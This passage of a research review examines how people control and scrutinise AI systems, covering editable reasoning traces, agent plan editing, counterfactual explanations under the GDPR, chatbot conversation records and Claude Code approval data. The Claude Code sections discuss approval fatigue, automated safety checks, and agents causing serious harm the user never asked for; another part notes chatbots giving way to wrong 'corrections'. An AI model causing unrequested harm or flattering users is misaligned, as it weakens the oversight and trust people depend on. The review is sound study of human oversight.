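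Adenuga and Dodge cite a study of social media in which people were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Designers could exploit this effect. Adenuga and Dodge suggest that illusory controls could sometimes be useful when little is at stake, as long as people also have real ones. Someone who relies on a medical chatbot would have good reason to object to a dummy control, because it might stop them from looking for one that worked.

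### Editing a model's reasoning

A language model's reasoning trace is ordinary text, so people can edit it without knowing anything about word probabilities. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Hippo, which turns the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics. Hippo stops when it needs information about the user, such as their budget for a trip. Users can add, change, delete or regenerate any part of the tree, and the model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

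Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and a plainer program for another, with dilemmas such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. Both programs showed the AI's reasoning and let people edit it, but the plainer one presented it as continuous text and did not stop to ask questions. People rated how easily they could control the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plainer program, and they felt more confident about their decision with Hippo. Their satisfaction with the answer did not differ significantly (6.06 with Hippo and 5.50 with the plainer program), though a trial this small could easily miss a modest difference.

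People could see and edit the reasoning in both programs, so the greater sense of control must have come from the layout, the questions or both. The questions probably mattered a good deal, because everyone answered them but people rarely changed the tree without being asked. One participant said of the plainer program, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Another thought less of the model because it asked for confirmation so often.

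Seven people read Hippo's answer more cautiously than the other program's, and seven read it less cautiously. One of the less cautious readers said they trusted the answer to reflect the feedback they had given. That trust is sensible when the question is what to say to a friend who keeps eating your food, because the answer depends largely on what the user wants. It would be riskier for a question about ibuprofen, because an answer can reflect everything a patient typed and still be wrong about the drug.

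Users also can't assume that an edit will take effect, since DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did not use the reasons that Hao and colleagues planted in its trace. Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that support each sentence of the answer. But another model, GPT-4o, makes these links by judging whether the texts fit together, so they don't record what caused the sentence.

Pang and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy, because their dilemmas had no right answers. *Vis-CoT* (2025) describes a similar program that shows reasoning as a graph, in which people can cut wrong steps and add premises. On standard problem sets, these edits raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 24 percentage points compared with methods that didn't involve a person. One set, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems that many adults can solve unaided, so some of the gain may have come from people supplying correct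 steps they already knew.

### Editing a plan before an agent carries it out

Mistakes in a plan can matter more once a system acts on it, for example by moving money. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI agent that could handle six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent, based on the now very old GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action during execution, and others could do both or neither. Everyone saw the plan, so differences between the groups had to come from the control they were given.

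Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. The table compares how often people got the right result with and without the chance to edit the plan, averaged over people who could and couldn't intervene later.

| Task | Original plan | Could not edit the plan | Could edit the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 11% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 75% | 70% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 43% | 44% |
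| Set alarms | Good | 92% | 78% |
| Book flights | Good | 94% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 15% | 12% |

Editing the plan clearly helped with the currency exchange, but about nine in ten people who could edit it still got the wrong result. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. People could fix this by splitting the step, and a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

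Editing clearly hurt when people set alarms. The plan was already as good as it could be, and people's edits lowered both its quality and the number of correct results. Experts also rated the flight and trip plans lower after people edited them. On average, editing raised the share of correct results by about 3 percentage points for the flawed plans and lowered it by about 6 points for the good ones. If those averages held elsewhere, editing would help overall only if at least about seven in ten plans were flawed. This estimate is rough because only the differences for the currency exchange and the alarms were statistically significant.

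Participants edited good plans partly because they couldn't tell them from flawed ones. Among people who couldn't edit, 87% trusted the flawed plans to lead to the right result, the same share as for the good plans, according to averages calculated from the paper's figures. All the plans looked plausible because they were well organized and covered most of what the task required. A plan's quality also didn't reliably predict its result. The flawed plan for the credit card usually worked, and the good plan for Japan usually failed.

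The trip to Japan failed because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could intervene at each step got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. Those who could intervene still usually got a wrong result, even though this mistake was easier to catch than most because they could compare the itinerary with the instructions in front of them.

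Letting people edit the plan or check each action did not improve calibrated trust overall. Control also took effort, and people who could edit the plan were less sure of it, while those who checked each action were less sure of the outcome. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people who could make adjustments were more satisfied. This may be because changing a number by a few points is easy, while editing a plan reminds people how many things could go wrong.

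He and colleagues conclude that designers should fit people's involvement to the task instead of asking for it everywhere. They suggest, for example, letting the agent complete a simulated run first, so that people can see the consequences before deciding whether to change the plan. In the trial, people could not return to the plan once the agent had started work, so anyone who then noticed a missing step could not add it.

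Newer agents presumably write fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5 did, so fewer plans would need correction and people would have more chances to spoil a good one by editing it. Editing could still be worthwhile if the remaining mistakes were expensive ones, such as a payment to the wrong account. The trial counted every wrong result equally, whether it involved an alarm or thousands of dollars.

### Editing what a system assumes

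A plan can also be wrong because the user never said what they wanted. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) addresses this with a tool for making images, stories and videos. If someone requests a picture of a cat's party, the tool asks a few questions and shows a diagram of how it interprets the request. Solid borders mark things the user mentioned, such as the cat, and dashed borders mark things the tool has assumed, such as a patio. The user can change any of them, or leave a choice to the tool, before it makes the picture.

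Wang and Pushkarna hope that people who correct a system's assumptions early will be less inclined to settle for its first output. Eight of their colleagues at Google tried the tool for half an hour and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The average was 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control. All eight said the tool's questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did.

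Their sense of ownership was much more divided, averaging 3.22. Four people felt the result was very much their own. Another felt no ownership, because the tool had offered options at every step and by the end they no longer knew whether the picture was what they had wanted. A list may offer four options that the user would never have thought of, and choosing between them can feel like making a decision while the system sets the direction.

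The study tested the tool on eight colleagues without a control group, so it can suggest ideas but can't show that the tool caused any of these feelings. The participants compared it with other tools from memory, and nobody independently judged whether the pictures came closer to what the participants had intended. The diagram provided both explanation and control, so the study can't separate their effects.

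A language model writes the diagram from the user's request, so the diagram may not show what the picture would have contained without any edits. The tool turns the user's changes into a new request for the image generator. The edits can still be useful, since a request that specifies a garden is more likely to produce a picture with one, and people can check the result by looking at the picture.

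### Contesting a decision about oneself

Most of the users in these trials could change something before the system finished. But someone a lender has turned down usually can't edit the plan or adjust the score. They need to know what to change before they apply again, or what was wrong with the decision if they want to challenge it. A counterfactual explanation can help by describing a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision.

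Suppose a lender uses this invented formula, with income and debt in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 80:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + age

An applicant aged 28 earns €30,000 and owes €6,000. Their score is 60 − 18 + 28 = 70, so the lender refuses. The applicant needs ten more points, and several counterfactual explanations are true:

- With an income of €35,000, you would have got the loan.
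- With about €3,340 less debt, you would have got the loan.
- At the age of 38, you would have got the loan.

The applicant may be able to act on the explanation about debt without knowing the rest of the formula. Vaassen thinks people need this kind of knowledge to plan their lives. The explanation about age is just as accurate, but the applicant can only respond to it by waiting ten years. The usefulness of the debt explanation also depends on circumstances the formula leaves out, such as whether the applicant has money to repay the debt.

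Suppose the applicant cuts the debt to €2,600 over the next few months. The old formula would give them 60 − 7.8 + 28 = 80.2, enough for the loan. But the lender has since updated its model with new data, and each thousand euros of income now counts for 1.8 points instead of 2. The applicant scores 54 − 7.8 + 28 = 74.2, and the lender refuses again. The explanation was faithful when the lender gave it, but it described a model the lender no longer uses. A lender could prevent this without changing the explanation, by promising to honour the old terms for a fixed period.

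A counterfactual explanation can also fail to help someone contest a decision. If the applicant owed only €2,000 and the €6,000 was a clerical error, the correct score would have been 60 − 6 + 28 = 82. Advice to reduce their debt might never reveal the error unless the lender also told them what figure it had used. Someone who believes that lenders shouldn't consider age needs to know that this one did, but the lender could give the true explanation about income without mentioning age.

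### The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, people can sometimes demand such information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. It also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. That case did not settle how much the person is entitled to know.

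The question came back to the Court of Justice in case C-203/22. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, describes how an Austrian phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, a court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had profiled CK, but it gave only limited explanations. The city of Vienna then had to enforce the order, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

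The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit assessment must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula alone would not be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient.

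In the loan example, the applicant should therefore learn that the lender used their income, debt and age, and what would have changed the outcome. That could expose both the clerical error and the use of age. A company may object that the details are trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22* notes that an authority or court can weigh the company's interests against the person's in closed proceedings. The applicant might then have to rely on officials to examine an explanation they can't see in full.

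The ruling concerned what CK was entitled to know, and did not oblige the operator to offer a contract. For some automated decisions, the GDPR also lets people contest the result and ask for a human to intervene, which gives them a way to use what they learn. None of the trials described here tested whether people who receive such an explanation win more challenges, or succeed more often when they reapply, than people with the same right to appeal but no explanation.

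## Evidence from conversation records, workplaces and surveys

Participants in an experiment know they are being asked to judge an AI system's answer. At home or at work, people can accept an answer without questioning it, or check it unobserved. Records of everyday use show what people do unprompted, but rarely whether they were right.

### Checking and challenging in chatbot conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. Each exchange is one answer and the user's next message. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who opted in.

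A language model read the exchanges and sorted the users' replies into four groups:

- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging:** the user says the answer is wrong, or offers a correction or an alternative.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer contained nothing to check, or the reply didn't engage with it.

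A reply that did several of these things counted as challenging if it contained a challenge, and otherwise as checking if it contained a check. If the person with the headache had replied "Thanks, should I take it with food?", that would count as accepting, because the question builds on the advice without doubting it. "My leaflet says not to" would count as challenging, even if they had misread the leaflet.

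About three-quarters of the exchanges qualified. In 28.7% of these, users checked or challenged the answer, which Biswas and Lin call scrutiny. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

The true figure may be higher. One reviewer classified 650 of the labelled replies without seeing the labels, and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" labels. A reply wrongly labelled as accepting either contained some scrutiny or should not have been counted, and correcting either mistake raises the rate of scrutiny. If the reviewer was right and the same error rates held throughout, users scrutinized between 29% and 42% of qualifying answers (a range calculated here from the published figures). Nobody has tested whether a second reviewer would agree with the first.

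The study didn't assess the accuracy of the answers, so it can't show whether users mainly questioned the wrong ones.

Scrutiny varied widely. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people had asked for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). One reason could be that users notice bad technical advice at once if their program crashes, but get no such immediate sign that a paragraph is bland.

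### Claims of authority and visible sources

Users can check an answer more easily if it links to a source. In the qualifying exchanges, 31.9% of answers invoked an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address.

Two problems make the ratio less reliable. Biswas and Lin searched for appeals to authority with a list of phrases, and a reviewer agreed with only about two-thirds of a small sample of the matches. Allowing for this lowers the share to about 21% and the ratio to 16 to 1. The records may also lack sources that users saw on their screens. Wording that resembled a citation appeared in 10.3% of Perplexity's answers, and about 40% of those answers had no source attached in the record. The gap between claims of authority and sources is probably real, but its size in the products themselves is uncertain.

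People checked and challenged answers with web addresses more than otherwise similar answers without them. Links might prompt people to look closely, or people who already doubted a chatbot may have asked it for links and kept doubting it. Kim and colleagues' experiment, which assigned sources at random, is better evidence of how links affect readers.

### Reasoning traces in the records

Some records preserved a model's reasoning trace, so Biswas and Lin could compare how people replied to answers with and without one. They used a relative risk ratio, which measures how much more often people checked or challenged an answer, relative to accepting it, when a trace was present. If people made 20 challenges for every 100 acceptances without a trace, a ratio of 1.50 would mean 30 challenges for every 100 acceptances with one. The comparison accounted for the opening topic, the answer's length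 and position in the conversation, and the model.

| Exchanges | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| WildChat | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Requests for information, both collections | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Help with writing, both collections | 1.35 | 1.50 |

In ShareChat, people questioned answers more often when they came with a reasoning trace. In WildChat, they challenged answers with a trace less often than other answers, and checked them about as often. The paper describes traces in WildChat as favouring checking over challenging. The ratio of checks to challenges was higher for answers with a trace, but only because people challenged these answers less.

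The WildChat result fits the experiments in which visible reasoning made people view a model more favourably, but the ShareChat result doesn't. Neither result shows that the trace caused the difference. People may turn to a reasoning model for harder questions, which give them more to dispute, and the two collections differ in their users, their models and how they stored the text. The transcripts also don't show whether anyone read the trace. Many interfaces collapse it, so a user could challenge an answer without knowing it was there.

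The features of an answer were weak predictors of what users would do next. A statistical model that used them to predict the user's reply scored an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. A model that used the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript contains only what the user typed. A user who doubts an answer but says nothing would count as accepting it, and so would one who checks a leaflet, finds that the chatbot was right and carries on. A user who looks elsewhere and finds a mistake might come back with a correction, which would count as a challenge even though the checking happened outside the chat.

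The study also had to leave out answers that received no reply. This is a serious gap for questions about control, because the last answer in a conversation is often the one people act on. The person with the headache might read the advice, close the window and then take the tablet or ring a pharmacist, but the data would not show either choice.

Challenges that appear in the records can still be mistaken or unhelpful. Users can "correct" a right answer, and the chatbot may give way. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the system that made the claim also answers the question, so the user may get more confident wording without any new evidence. The records therefore show that people quite often use the control a conversation gives them, but not how often this gets them a better answer.

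### Explanations at work

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment that compared people doing real work with and without explanations. They ran it with MIT Solve, which funds ventures that aim at social benefit. The 228 evaluators, 72 of whom the researchers classed as experts, judged whether real entries to a competition on fairer access to health care, 48 in all, were good enough for the next stage.

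Evaluators worked without AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with both a recommendation and a written justification. The researchers caution that the justifications were plausible stories that fitted the recommendation and didn't reveal how the model had reached it.

With either kind of AI help, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI recommended failing an entry on factual criteria, a justification made no significant difference to whether evaluators followed the recommendation. When the criteria called for personal judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a justification. This was equally true of experts and non-experts. The reverse would arguably have been better, because a written justification is most useful when it can point to facts, and evaluators have most to contribute on matters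 of opinion.

The team also tracked mouse movements. When the AI recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a justification. Lane and colleagues interpret this as a sign of closer scrutiny. They may be right, but people who had already decided to overrule the AI may also have clicked around to find support for their decision.

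*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the experiment covering 3,002 decisions, reports that people given AI recommendations, with or without justifications, outperformed people working alone, but that adding justifications brought no further improvement. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a 2026 revision found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a justification. The justifications made people less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong and led them to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through.

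The two versions differ on whether people with justifications did better than people with no AI, so that comparison is best left open. Both report that the justifications increased compliance without improving decisions. The expert panel is a reasonable standard for a first round of screening, though it can be wrong, particularly about unconventional ideas. The evaluators were doing a real task for a real organization, which makes it harder to attribute the similar laboratory results to inattentive online workers.

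In some workplaces, staff can overrule a system but hardly ever do. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for France's data protection authority, discusses the case behind the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores. The German company SCHUFA supplied the scores to banks, where an employee formally made each lending decision. According to Barot, employees never contested the score, so the Court did not regard their involvement as meaningful.

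People may defer in this way even when they understand how the score works. Barot notes that people may find it risky to depart from a system's advice if others hold the system responsible for the decision. An employee who makes a bad loan can blame the score if they followed it, but has to answer for the loan personally if they ignored it. People who have little time also tend to follow the advice. A better explanation would not change who gets blamed or give people more time.

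Professionals may become more sceptical of AI recommendations with experience without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Barot describes a study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, sometimes with a recommendation and a brief justification from a machine-learning system. Overall, they did about as well with the system as without it, but when it was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who had no access to it. Clinicians more familiar with such systems followed the recommendations less often, whether right or wrong.

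ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment in lending, where "structured disagreement" between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The gains came from correcting particular cases where the two disagreed, not from loosening standards generally, which is much closer to what calibrated trust is supposed to achieve. ASU News credits the way the lender organized the decision, so the result supports giving people a defined occasion to disagree but provides little evidence about whether they also need the algorithm's reasons.

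### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents leave unusually detailed records of human control because users can approve, refuse or stop the agents' actions. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally needed the user's permission for each command or file change. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the records show habits that a one-hour experiment would miss.

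*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, analyzes these records. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to notes on the analysis at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, and the rate rose from 5% to about 9%.

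These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Experienced users may therefore have replaced approval with interruption as their means of control, and an occasional well-timed interruption could be more useful than many approvals. But the rates don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes trust as building steadily, and adds that some users may just have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

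Later figures suggest that approval had become a weak form of control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. This rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also have approved 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless.

The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

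An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught six that it missed. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default for most individual and team plans. Safe actions now go ahead without a request for approval, but the agent starts asking again if the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. People might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests, so people evidently don't always want to check. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the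 automated check. Users chose their own mode in those sessions, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

Users approved almost every request to run a single command, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Requests to run a command are frequent, technical and usually harmless. Plans come up less often and describe what the agent is about to do for the user, who knows best whether that is what they wanted. Some rejections were presumably changes of mind, and He and colleagues found that people can make a good plan worse as well as improve a bad one. Even so, the rejection rate shows that the same users do exercise control when they can answer the question they are asked.

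These records count approvals, refusals and interruptions, but they don't show whether reading the agent's reasoning affected those decisions. They don't separate users who had read Claude's reasons from users who had only seen the command or had watched a test fail. A company could make that comparison fairly easily, at least for users who have to click to open the reasoning.

### What people say they want and what they do

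People may not act on the wishes they express in surveys. They can tell a pollster that they want more control over AI, or want its decisions explained, without giving anything up. Using that control takes time and attention, and the benefit of checking any one answer may be small, as it was in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts tried a prototype that gave advice on shift plans, with and without explanations. They welcomed the explanations, and four said explanations increased their trust or made them more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations didn't significantly change how much of the advice they accepted, how confident they were in their decisions, or their scores on a trust questionnaire.

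Eye tracking showed that when an explanation was on the screen, the experts looked more at it and less at the shift plan, which they needed to examine to judge the advice. They would have seemed satisfied in an interview, but their eye movements raise the concern that they had replaced some of their own checking with reading the explanation.

People may also avoid an explanation because they suspect they won't like it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied people who made lending decisions using an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment still sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely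 to skip the explanations than people whose pay didn't depend on the outcome, according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones.

These participants avoided explanations when knowing more would have made it awkward to take the money, though they could probably have told a pollster sincerely that lenders should explain their AI systems. Chan also found a less self-serving reason for low demand. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations that would have helped them combine the AI's prediction with what they already knew, even though using both made their decisions more accurate. How often people use explanations, or say in surveys that they want them, therefore doesn't prove whether explanations work.

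People may want control over an AI system even if they check few of its answers. Train passengers want an emergency handle in every carriage, though most will never pull it. Similarly, a chatbot user who questions three answers in ten may be content to have the option of questioning the other seven.

The wish for more control and the recorded behaviour may also concern different systems. Someone who says they want more control over AI in their life may be thinking of an employer's hiring software or a bank's credit score. People don't talk to those systems, so no transcript could show them asking for a reason, and often they have no button to press.
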